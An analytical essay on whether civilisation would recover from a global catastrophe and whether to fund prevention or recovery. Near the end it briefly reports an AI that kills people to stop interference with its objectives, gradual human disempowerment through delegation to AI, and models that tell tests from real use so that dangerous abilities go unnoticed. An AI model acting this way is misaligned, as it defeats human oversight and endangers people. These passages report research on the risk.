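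### Would people abolish slavery a second time?

Slavery existed in most farming civilisations, so a rebuilt civilisation might practise it for a very long time. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that abolition might not have happened without particular people and events. Eric Williams had argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that industry was making slavery unprofitable and that abolition only ended an institution already in decline. Few historians have accepted this since 1977, when Seymour Drescher argued in *Econocide* that Britain gave up its slave trade while it was still profitable.

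MacAskill relies largely on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who in *Making Sense of Moral Change* traces the British abolition campaign of the late 1780s to the American Revolution and its aftermath. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Brown rejects the idea that abolition was bound to come as people grew richer and better educated. The historian Wyman-McCarthy writes in HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) that almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable.

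This evidence explains when abolition happened better than it shows that abolition might never have happened. The American Revolution may explain why the campaign began in the 1780s, but without it some other event might have started one in the 1880s. We also have no independent cases to compare. Several northern American states and revolutionary France acted against slavery in the same decades, but their campaigners shared many religious and political ideas with the British. Survivors of a modern collapse would also start out believing that slavery is wrong, a belief that campaigners in 1780 could not take for granted.

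Others expect wealth, trade and education to push any society towards similar values. Traders gain from dealing fairly with strangers, and people who can read are harder to keep obedient. In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Nick Beckstead reports a conversation with the historian David Christian, who said that four regions with little contact with each other developed along similar lines at different speeds: Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific. Christian warned that many historians distrust claims of inevitability.

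Societies that developed independently resembled each other mostly in having farming, cities and states. The states that arose separately in Egypt, China, Mexico and Peru were all steeply hierarchical, and the Aztecs kept slaves, as the Romans did. These cases are therefore better evidence that hierarchy would return than that equal rights would. Rich countries today are more often democratic than poor ones, but they grew rich while trading with, copying or fighting each other, so we can't tell how much of their resemblance comes from wealth itself.

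### Would democracy return?

In a 2025 essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill gives two reasons why a catastrophe could leave the world less democratic. It might destroy existing democracies, and he would expect a rerun of history to produce less democracy than we have now. OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, disputes the first reason. A nuclear winter would probably do the least damage to Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa, which are unusually democratic. OscarD got this list partly by asking AI models, but it fits Boyd and Wilson's research on island refuges. The argument does not apply to a pandemic, since there is no particular reason to expect one to spare democracies.

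OscarD had the AI model Claude list 74 major past civilisations and rate how democratic each was, then checked the doubtful cases. Democracy seemed to have arisen independently about four times: in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois of North America, and in Tlaxcala, Mexico. OscarD calls this weak evidence, but concludes that a few dozen independent societies would probably include at least one with democratic elements.

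If each society had a 4 in 74 chance of becoming a democracy, or about 5%, 40 isolated societies would have an 89% chance of producing at least one. But one small democracy would matter little if a dictatorship industrialised first and conquered it. If every society were equally likely to industrialise first, the chance that a democracy did so would be only 5%. For that chance to reach 50%, each democracy would have to be 17.5 times as likely to industrialise first as each of the other societies.

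OscarD thinks democracies would have an advantage, and cites *Why Nations Fail* by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The book distinguishes inclusive institutions, which let many people take part in government, from extractive ones, through which a few exploit the rest. Acemoglu and Robinson think inclusive institutions keep innovation going. The writer Brian Tomasik finds some hope in the same theory in *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013).

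Under the same theory, however, extractive states can grow while they are far behind the technological frontier. Survivors with ruins and textbooks would be in that position, because they could copy inventions instead of making new ones. Inclusive institutions would therefore have the least advantage during rebuilding. Tomasik thinks technology is more inevitable than democracy, because rival states force each other to adopt better weapons whatever their politics.

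Survivors' memory of democracy is a better reason for optimism. If rebuilding took decades or a few centuries, people in Australia or New Zealand would probably remember elections and want them back. The 5% figure comes from societies that had no earlier democracy to copy, so it is probably too low for people who have one. Books might preserve the idea for much longer, since the founders of the United States took lessons from Greek and Roman republics that had been gone for many centuries.

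### Who would control the food and the weapons?

Kemp's account of how hierarchies begin suggests that survivors could quickly become unequal. For example, one family in a fishing village might find the best spot and learn to smoke its catch. It could then feed its neighbours in a bad season, so they would owe it favours, and arm a few of them to guard the store. The others couldn't easily leave, because they would depend on the same water. Within a generation or two, the family might run the village. After a nuclear war, a gang that seized a grain silo could gain similar control without most of these steps.

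Kemp's conditions for such rule are food that is easy to seize, monopolised weapons and nowhere to go. All three could hold in a nuclear winter, since nearly all the food would be in guarded stores and the fields outside would be frozen. A pandemic would leave fields, animals and empty houses across the country, so people could walk away from a bad ruler.

A collapse that removes a hierarchy does not guarantee lasting equality. People in many early settlements moved away or killed their rulers, often during a drought. Some of those places then prospered as more equal communities, but in many cases hierarchy gradually returned.

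Empty land can also give rulers a reason to stop people from leaving. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that free land, free peasants and a landowning class that does no farm work can't all exist together. If land is plentiful, peasants can farm for themselves, so landowners must either pay them well or hold them by force.

Europe after the Black Death is a partial test of Domar's argument. In England, Parliament tried to hold down wages and restrict workers' movement with the Statute of Labourers in 1351. The law failed in the long run because landowners kept competing for workers, and serfdom had mostly disappeared by about 1500. In Poland, Prussia and Bohemia, however, nobles restricted peasants' right to leave and demanded more unpaid labour during the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, and some form of serfdom lasted into the eighteenth or nineteenth century.

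Historians disagree about why the regions diverged. Western peasants often had stronger village communities and more towns to flee to, while eastern nobles had more power over their kings and could sell grain to western cities. The plague can't be the whole cause, since eastern serfdom hardened a century or more after it, and parts of the east may have lost fewer people. Still, labour was scarce in both regions and workers gained their freedom only in the west, so a shortage of people does not by itself free the survivors, and the balance of power beforehand probably mattered more.

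A reader of the GiveWell essay cited the gains western peasants made after the plague as evidence that a huge catastrophe can promote social progress. Beckstead replied that the plague struck before the rapid progress of recent centuries began, so it can't show whether that progress would survive a similar shock. The world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic came later, but by the estimates he uses, each killed at most about 5% of the world's people.

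### Would survivors trust each other?

MacAskill expects people after a catastrophe to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open to new moral ideas. OscarD is less sure, because ruthless people might do best in the first months by looting, but groups that worked together would probably outlast them over several years.

A 2016 review co-written by Joseph Henrich, Edward Miguel and others combined surveys and experiments from many countries. It found that people who had experienced wartime violence tended to cooperate more afterwards, for example by joining local groups. There was some evidence that they cooperated mainly within their own community, so the effect may not make peace with outsiders more likely. Close-knit groups that distrusted each other might rebuild their villages well but struggle to restore international cooperation. These wars also took place in a world with functioning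 states and aid agencies, so the findings may not apply after a global collapse.

People may also look for someone to blame. During the Black Death, townspeople in many parts of Europe accused Jews of poisoning wells and murdered them. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found in 2012 that German towns where these massacres took place had more antisemitic violence in the 1920s and more votes for the Nazi party. Even if the massacres reflected older hatred and did not cause the later violence, the finding shows that attitudes can persist locally for almost 600 years.

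After an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, survivors would have good reason to blame scientists. Rodriguez expects hostility to technology to slow recovery by at most a tenth. Beckstead worries more, because advanced science depends on skilled people and supportive institutions in fairly few places. If a catastrophe destroyed those places, or the public turned against them, progress might stall for decades or longer. But some fear of dangerous technology might prevent a second disaster.

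### Would survivors learn from the disaster?

A catastrophe might warn people to design better institutions, but Beckstead doubts that its lessons would be broad enough. The 1918 pandemic still helps persuade people to prepare for other pandemics, but it did little to make them more careful about nuclear weapons. One commenter thought that a disaster caused by poor cooperation would teach a more general lesson. Beckstead answered that failures of cooperation probably helped cause many devastating wars, and those wars did not make it much easier for countries to cooperate on climate change.

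He may be too pessimistic about institutions. Governments founded the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second, and both were meant to do more than prevent a repeat of the last war. But new institutions do not always last. Germany adopted a democratic constitution in 1919, and Hitler destroyed that democracy within 15 years.

After 1945, West Germany and Japan became lasting democracies under mainly American occupation, while East Germany became a dictatorship under Soviet occupation. The occupying powers seem to have shaped these governments at least as much as any lesson the people drew from defeat. After a worldwide collapse, there might be no outside power to impose either system. So the early 1920s, when exhausted countries tried new constitutions with little outside protection, may be a closer guide than the late 1940s.

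### Could a bad start become permanent?

In the past, even very oppressive regimes ended when rulers died, rivals invaded or new technology shifted the balance of power. MacAskill worries that these checks could disappear. A world government would have no competitors, and advanced AI might enforce a ruler's laws indefinitely. A collapse might make a single world power more likely, because the first region to reindustrialise could dominate the rest. Denkenberger, commenting on OscarD's essay, adds that even a temporary decline in values could do permanent harm if it came while people were deciding what goals to give very capable AI.

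Like Ord, Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* would count such a permanent regime as an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki note that humanity could recover from a collapse and still end up permanently disempowered. Regaining today's technology would therefore not be enough to avoid an existential catastrophe, and might even give a dictatorship the means to last.

### Who decides what counts as better?

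Every culture tends to judge the past by its own values. OscarD points out that the Romans were probably proud of their moral progress too, though he thinks the case for real progress since then is strong. Beckstead says he judges progress by broadly utilitarian values, and he lists democracy, religious tolerance, the end of slavery and women's equality among its results. Many people who are not utilitarians would accept that list, including most of the people harmed by slavery or by being denied the vote.

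There is much less agreement that a good recovery has to lead back to industry and growth. In *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a New Republic critic objects that people who give most weight to the far future would call a peaceful, ecologically balanced society a catastrophe if it never developed further, even if it lasted hundreds of millions of years. In *Democratising Risk*, Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue more broadly that the most influential approach to existential risk relies on a moral outlook that few people share. They want researchers to state their moral assumptions, draw on a wider range of views and let the public deliberate about which futures are worth aiming for.

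A society without factories would not necessarily be a failure. If survivors kept germ theory, equal rights and the habit of sharing food, they might live better than most people did in 1800. But before modern medicine, roughly half of all children died before adulthood, and hygiene alone would not replace vaccines and antibiotics, which are hard to make in quantity without industry.

A peaceful farming world might also be hard to maintain. If Tomasik is right that rivalry drives technology, one ambitious state with cannons could force its neighbours to industrialise or submit. Survivors who preferred a simpler life would need a way to defend it, or an agreement their neighbours would keep for centuries.

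## Should effort go to preventing catastrophes or to recovering from them?

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the bigger difference was between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater".

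Parfit's reason was how long the future could be. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history lasted one day, the 5,000 years so far would take up less than half a second. A war that killed everyone would also destroy all the history still to come. Parfit thought two different groups would agree with him. Utilitarians would regret the lost happiness, while people who care little about the sum of happiness but value science, art and progress towards a just world would regret that the highest achievements never came. Matthew Rendall, in a paper on population ethics, quotes an estimate that a war killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than one killing 99% of people.

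Some people deny that a lost future is a loss. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) describes the position that extinction in itself makes things neither better nor worse, and that what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist. On that view we should mainly count the victims. In a world of eight billion, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion people and killing the last 1% adds 80 million, so the majority whom Parfit disagreed with would be right.

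### How the chance of recovery changes the sum

In his comparison, Parfit assumes that the surviving 1% would restore civilisation. Rodriguez started her research because she was unsure of this. She told 80,000 Hours that she had concluded a nuclear winter was unlikely to cause extinction, then realised she had no idea whether a collapse would be as bad as extinction.

A simple formula shows how the two fit together. Measure the loss as a share of the value that humanity's long-run future would otherwise have:

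long-run loss = P(extinction) + P(collapse) × (1 − r × v)

Here r is the chance that survivors of a collapse recover industrial civilisation, and v is the value of the rebuilt future relative to the one we would have had. If recovery is certain and the rebuilt future is just as good, r × v is 1 and a collapse causes no long-term loss. If recovery is impossible, a collapse is as bad as extinction. The first term includes permanent dictatorships and similar outcomes.

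The numbers below are invented. The optimistic r of 95% is close to MacAskill's estimate, and other people's guesses run far lower.

| | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of a collapse with survivors | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of recovery (r) | 95% | 60% |
| Relative worth of the rebuilt future (v) | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Loss from extinction | 1% | 1% |
| Loss from collapse | 0.5% | 3.2% |

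A collapse matters more than extinction when it is more than 1 / (1 − r × v) times as likely. That threshold is about ten in the optimistic column and 1.6 in the pessimistic one. So two people who agree on how likely every disaster is can still disagree about which to worry about more, because they disagree about recovery.

The next table gives the share of the future's value, in percentage points, that each improvement would save, according to the formula.

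| Improvement | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chance of extinction by a tenth | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cut the chance of collapse by a tenth | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Cut the chance of failing to recover by a tenth | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Prevention does more good than an equal proportional improvement in recovery in both columns, and it always will unless the rebuilt world is better than ours. Prevention avoids both the danger of failing to recover and the danger of recovering badly, whereas recovery work addresses only the first. If v were negative, meaning the rebuilt world would be worse than none, helping people to recover would do harm. Recovery work is therefore the better choice only if the same money buys a much bigger improvement, about two to three times as big in these examples.

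### The case for preparing to recover

The main reason to expect more from work on recovery is that few people have tried it. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Adaptation to and Recovery from Global Catastrophe*, Timothy Maher and Seth Baum criticised researchers in 2013 for studying global catastrophes and how to prevent them but neglecting what would happen to the survivors. They suggested making plans now and learning from pre-modern peoples, subsistence farmers and local disasters.

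Recovery plans can start from the stresses survivors would face rather than from the hazard that caused them. This is useful because different hazards cause many of the same stresses. An asteroid, a volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could all ruin harvests for years, so a plan for making food without sunlight would help after any of them. A treaty on warheads, by contrast, would only address the risk of nuclear war. Preparation can also cover dangers nobody has thought of yet, such as nuclear winter before 1982.

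Neglect alone is a weak reason to work on a problem, since people may be neglecting it because little can be done about it. 80,000 Hours agrees in *Civilisation resilience* that the subject gets very little attention, and thinks preparation could do a lot of good. It ranks the subject below its top problems, though, because it knows of fewer openings for high-impact work.

### Defence in layers

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), avoid choosing a single answer. They describe three layers that a danger has to get through before it kills everyone. Prevention stops the catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild. If c, g and e are the chances of getting through each layer, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of extinction is

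p = c × g × e

Suppose c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 1%, so p is 0.1%. Halving any one of the three halves p, so cutting e by half a percentage point does as much as cutting c by ten points. We should therefore compare how many times a given sum of money could halve each one, rather than how many points it would cut. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100% and almost nothing would reduce it, so money should go to deflecting the asteroid and securing food. For most other dangers, the easy improvements in any one layer soon run out, so a large enough budget should cover all three, though a small budget may do better concentrated on one.

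This analysis counts only extinction, and the layers look much less equal once we count all deaths. Suppose the global catastrophe in the example, which has a 10% chance of happening, kills four billion people. That gives 400 million expected deaths, plus another four million from the small chance that everyone else dies too. Halving c would save about 202 million expected lives, and halving e would save about two million. Food plans can reduce deaths both in the catastrophe itself and among those who survive it, so they are more valuable than measures that only help the last few survivors.

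The layers also affect each other, which the formula leaves out. In the deadliest accident in aviation, two aircraft collided on a runway. Terrorists had attacked another airport, and the diverted planes had crowded the runways and taxiways, so pilots could no longer keep to separate routes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think one global catastrophe could similarly disable the defences against the next.

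### Are resilient foods a better buy than AI safety?

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, compared spending about $100 million on research and plans for resilient foods with spending more on AI safety, which many people who study existential risk consider the top priority. They used a simulation that drew each uncertain input thousands of times from a range. One version took some of its inputs from a survey of researchers, and Sandberg chose the inputs for the other.

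Multiplying the survey version's average inputs shows roughly how it works. The chance of a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia is about 0.6% a year, or 12% over the 20 years for which the plans would stay useful. Such a war would reduce humanity's long-run potential by 42%, and preparation would avert 30% of that loss. Spending $100 million on preparation would therefore save about 1.5% of the long-run future in expectation. AI puts about 5% of the future at risk, and doubling the work on AI safety would avert 3% of that risk. Doubling it would mean adding about 500 researchers at $6 million each over their careers, so $3 billion would save about 0.16% of the future.

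The full simulation also allows for smaller food shortfalls, the extra recruits each AI researcher attracts, and the range of possible values for every input. In the survey version, the $100 million on food is on average about 20 times as cost-effective as spending on AI safety, and in Sandberg's version about 10 times. Denkenberger and colleagues are 84% confident, in the survey version, that even the last of those dollars would do more good than a dollar for AI safety, and 98% confident that the next dollar spent now would.

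The confidence figures cover uncertainty within the model, but its inputs are also open to doubt. ALLFED, the charity that stands to gain from the conclusion, ran the survey. Eight of the 32 researchers it contacted replied, and four of the eight had ties to ALLFED, including two of the paper's authors. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that the answers probably overstate both the damage and the benefit, and that the wording of the questions may have contributed. *The Unjournal*, which commissions public reviews of research, had three specialists evaluate the paper, and the authors published a reply in 2023.

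The most important input is the 42%, which combines guesses about collapse, r and v. Sandberg put it at 7%, and his version still favours food, partly because he assumed that the plans would cost less and stay useful for about 75 years. Ord's estimate of the risk would change the result. In *The Precipice* he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. If the chance of a war in that time is about 45%, as 0.6% a year implies, his estimate works out to a roughly 0.2% chance of permanent ruin per war. That figure leaves out partial losses, so it is not quite comparable with the 42%, but a loss 200 times smaller would more than cancel a twentyfold advantage.

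The other weak input is how long the food plans would stay useful. Denkenberger and colleagues note that very capable AI would make the plans obsolete, either by destroying humanity or by supplying much better technology. If that happened within five years, the advantage in the survey version would fall from 20 to about 5, and the advantage in Sandberg's version would disappear. The pace of AI progress since 2022 makes this objection more serious than when the paper came out.

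The comparison still supports the modest conclusion that the first few million dollars for resilient foods probably had unusually high returns, since less than $1 million had been spent directly on them by 2022. I trust that conclusion much more than the ratio of 20.

### Catastrophes that allow no recovery

The simplest argument for prevention is that it saves the people who would otherwise die in the catastrophe. In Parfit's second outcome, 7.92 billion people are dead whatever their successors build. Those deaths are certain if the war happens, while the hope of recovery is based on regional collapses, a few models and personal judgement.

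Prevention has its own uncertainties, though. Nobody knows which policies have kept the peace since 1945, and experts disagree even about whether a promise never to use nuclear weapons first would be desirable. Preventing nuclear war is also far better funded than recovering from one, at billions of dollars a year by Denkenberger and colleagues' estimate.

The argument for prevention is strongest when a catastrophe would probably kill any initial survivors too. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify dangers partly by how they would kill the last people alive. Stored food can help against a ruined climate, and isolation against a disease that travels with people. An enemy trying to kill everyone can anticipate survival plans and act against them. Their example is an AI system that improves much faster than its developers expected and kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives.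 The chance that such a global catastrophe ends in extinction is close to 100% and hard to halve, so nearly all the money should go to preventing these catastrophes and to stopping them from becoming global.

Ord considered AI the largest risk of the coming century, at about 1 in 10. He also pointed out that an AI catastrophe need not kill everyone. People might survive, perhaps with an economy, but permanently lose control over their future.

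Sienicki and Sienicki describe how this could happen without a disaster. People hand consequential decisions to AI systems, gradually lose the ability to make those decisions themselves, and eventually have no realistic way to take them back. They might be alive and prosperous throughout. Seed vaults and coal reserves would be irrelevant, since nothing would have physically collapsed. Preparation would mean keeping the right to overrule the systems, the ability to replace them, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

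They acknowledge that delegation alone is reversible, and they give no probability for any of their scenarios. They also insist that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why scattered groups of people would fail to survive and adapt, the same question Rodriguez asked about nuclear war. Societies could recover from some AI disasters. If someone used AI to make a pathogen, or a failure of shared software shut down power grids, survivors would need food, water and radios, as after any other catastrophe.

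Prevention may also be getting harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists loss of control among the risks of general-purpose AI. It also reports that models have become more likely to tell tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. This makes relying on prevention alone riskier, but it doesn't make recovery from a loss of control any more feasible.

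### After the first nuclear weapon

People could try to limit the scale of a nuclear war, as well as trying to prevent one or rebuild afterwards. Christian Ruhl argues for this in *Philanthropy to the right of boom*, written for Founders Pledge, which advises donors. "Boom" is the first use of a nuclear weapon, and work to the right of it deals with what follows, such as hotlines, plans for ending a war once it has begun, civil defence and emergency food.

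Ruhl argues that if a terrorist bomb would kill 100,000 people and an all-out war a billion, then, other things equal, preventing the war is 10,000 times as valuable. Nearly all the harm therefore comes from small wars that grow into large ones, or from wars that are large from the start. Yet when he searched a database of grants on nuclear issues, at most a thirtieth of the money had gone to work "right of boom", meaning after nuclear weapons are used. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, said he would be surprised if it was even that much. Ruhl told 80,000 Hours that after the MacArthur Foundation, the largest funder, withdrew from the field, he expected philanthropists to spend about $32 million a year on nuclear risk. At most a thirtieth of that $32 million would be about $1 million a year.

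Acton attributes the neglect to politics. People on the left don't want to admit that anyone could control a nuclear war, because that might justify new low-yield weapons, while people on the right fear looking like Dr Strangelove. Others think the work is hopeless because any nuclear war would escalate. Ruhl replies that nobody knows, since no two nuclear powers have ever used the weapons against each other, and that research might show whether escalation is inevitable. If it is, donors could stop funding the work.

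A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Philanthropy to the right of boom* objected that past spending makes this work look more neglected than it is, because governments would spend heavily on the response after a catastrophe, when it is too late to fund prevention. The objection holds for rescue and rationing, but a hotline has to exist before the crisis, and food factories need the advance plans and pilot plants that Richards recommends. Ruhl added that stopping a limited war from escalating is a kind of prevention, since it prevents the largest wars.

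### Does preparation make war likelier?

Leaders who believe their country could survive a nuclear war may be more willing to risk one. Critics of civil defence made this argument during the Cold War, and Ruhl treats it as a valid concern. One of his sources gives it some support. Chinese experts tend to believe that nobody could control a nuclear war once it had begun, and the scholars who studied their views think this belief discourages China's leaders from even limited use of nuclear weapons. Persuading them that such a war could be controlled might remove that restraint.

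Ruhl replies that wars can start by accident or through unintended escalation, when no leader has weighed the odds of survival, and that the world needs insurance against such wars. He adds that civil defence might deter an attack by making the attacker less sure of what its weapons would achieve. He accepts that neither argument settles the matter and wants donors to fund research on it.

Denkenberger and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the benefit of food plans would be lost if the plans removed the fear of famine after a nuclear war. Research on nuclear winter raised the expected death toll of a large war about tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions, and Mikhail Gorbachev later said this research was one reason he cut the Soviet arsenal. Arsenals shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended, which the team thinks reduced the potential damage by about 10%. A 1,000% rise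 in expected harm therefore brought a 10% fall in damage. If the relationship runs the same way in reverse, removing the fear of famine would cancel only about 1% of the benefit of food plans. To be cautious, the team used an average of 4% in the survey version.

This calculation is clever, but it rests on one episode and measures the size of arsenals, whereas the main worry is the chance of war. A better test of the objection is how much likelier preparation would have to make war before it did net harm. If preparation averts 30% of the long-run loss from a war, the threshold is about 43%. A stock of seed potatoes and some plans for converting paper mills seem unlikely to have that large an effect, because leaders would hardly notice them in a crisis. A national shelter programme or missile defences could plausibly have a larger effect, because rivals would see them and might respond.

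The answer also depends on whether a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter. If soot never reached the stratosphere, food plans would save far fewer people after a war, and making war even slightly more likely could outweigh that benefit. The plans would still be useful after an eruption or a crop disease. Plans that every country shares, including rivals, avoid much of the added risk of war because they give no side an advantage. In the 1960s Steuart Pittman, who ran American civil defence, proposed cooperating on it with the Soviet Union as a form of arms control.

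### Saving people who are alive today

None of this requires a view about the next billion years. Denkenberger and three colleagues estimated in 2016 that losing 10% of the world's harvest could kill about 500 million people, because prices would rise beyond what the poor could pay even though there would be enough food for everyone. This figure comes from ALLFED's summary of *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally*. Extreme weather on several continents, a crop disease or a regional nuclear war could each cause such a loss. The table gives the expected cost of saving one life today, from the 2022 paper. The last row, for comparison, comes from the charity evaluator GiveWell.

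| Work | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Resilient foods, for 10% shortfalls only | $0.20–$400 |
| AI safety | $16–$12,000 |
| Global health charities | $900–$7,000 |

The food figure holds up under fairly harsh assumptions. Sandberg estimates that a 10% shortfall has a 0.9% chance of happening each year. If $100 million of preparation stayed useful for 20 years and prevented only 1% of the deaths, it would save about 900,000 lives in expectation, at about $110 each. This result depends most on the assumed toll of 500 million deaths. If governments and aid agencies kept the toll to 10 million, the cost would rise to about $5,600 a life, no better than good health charities. The AI figure depends just as heavily on the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and on whether another researcher would reduce it.

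Someone who rejects Parfit's argument can therefore still support preventing catastrophes, limiting them and preparing to feed people through them. The case for leaving coal in the ground or burying manuals for distant generations is weaker if only people alive today count, because those measures would save hardly any of them. The case is stronger on the view Roberts describes, because the survivors' descendants would exist and we would owe them the best we could do.
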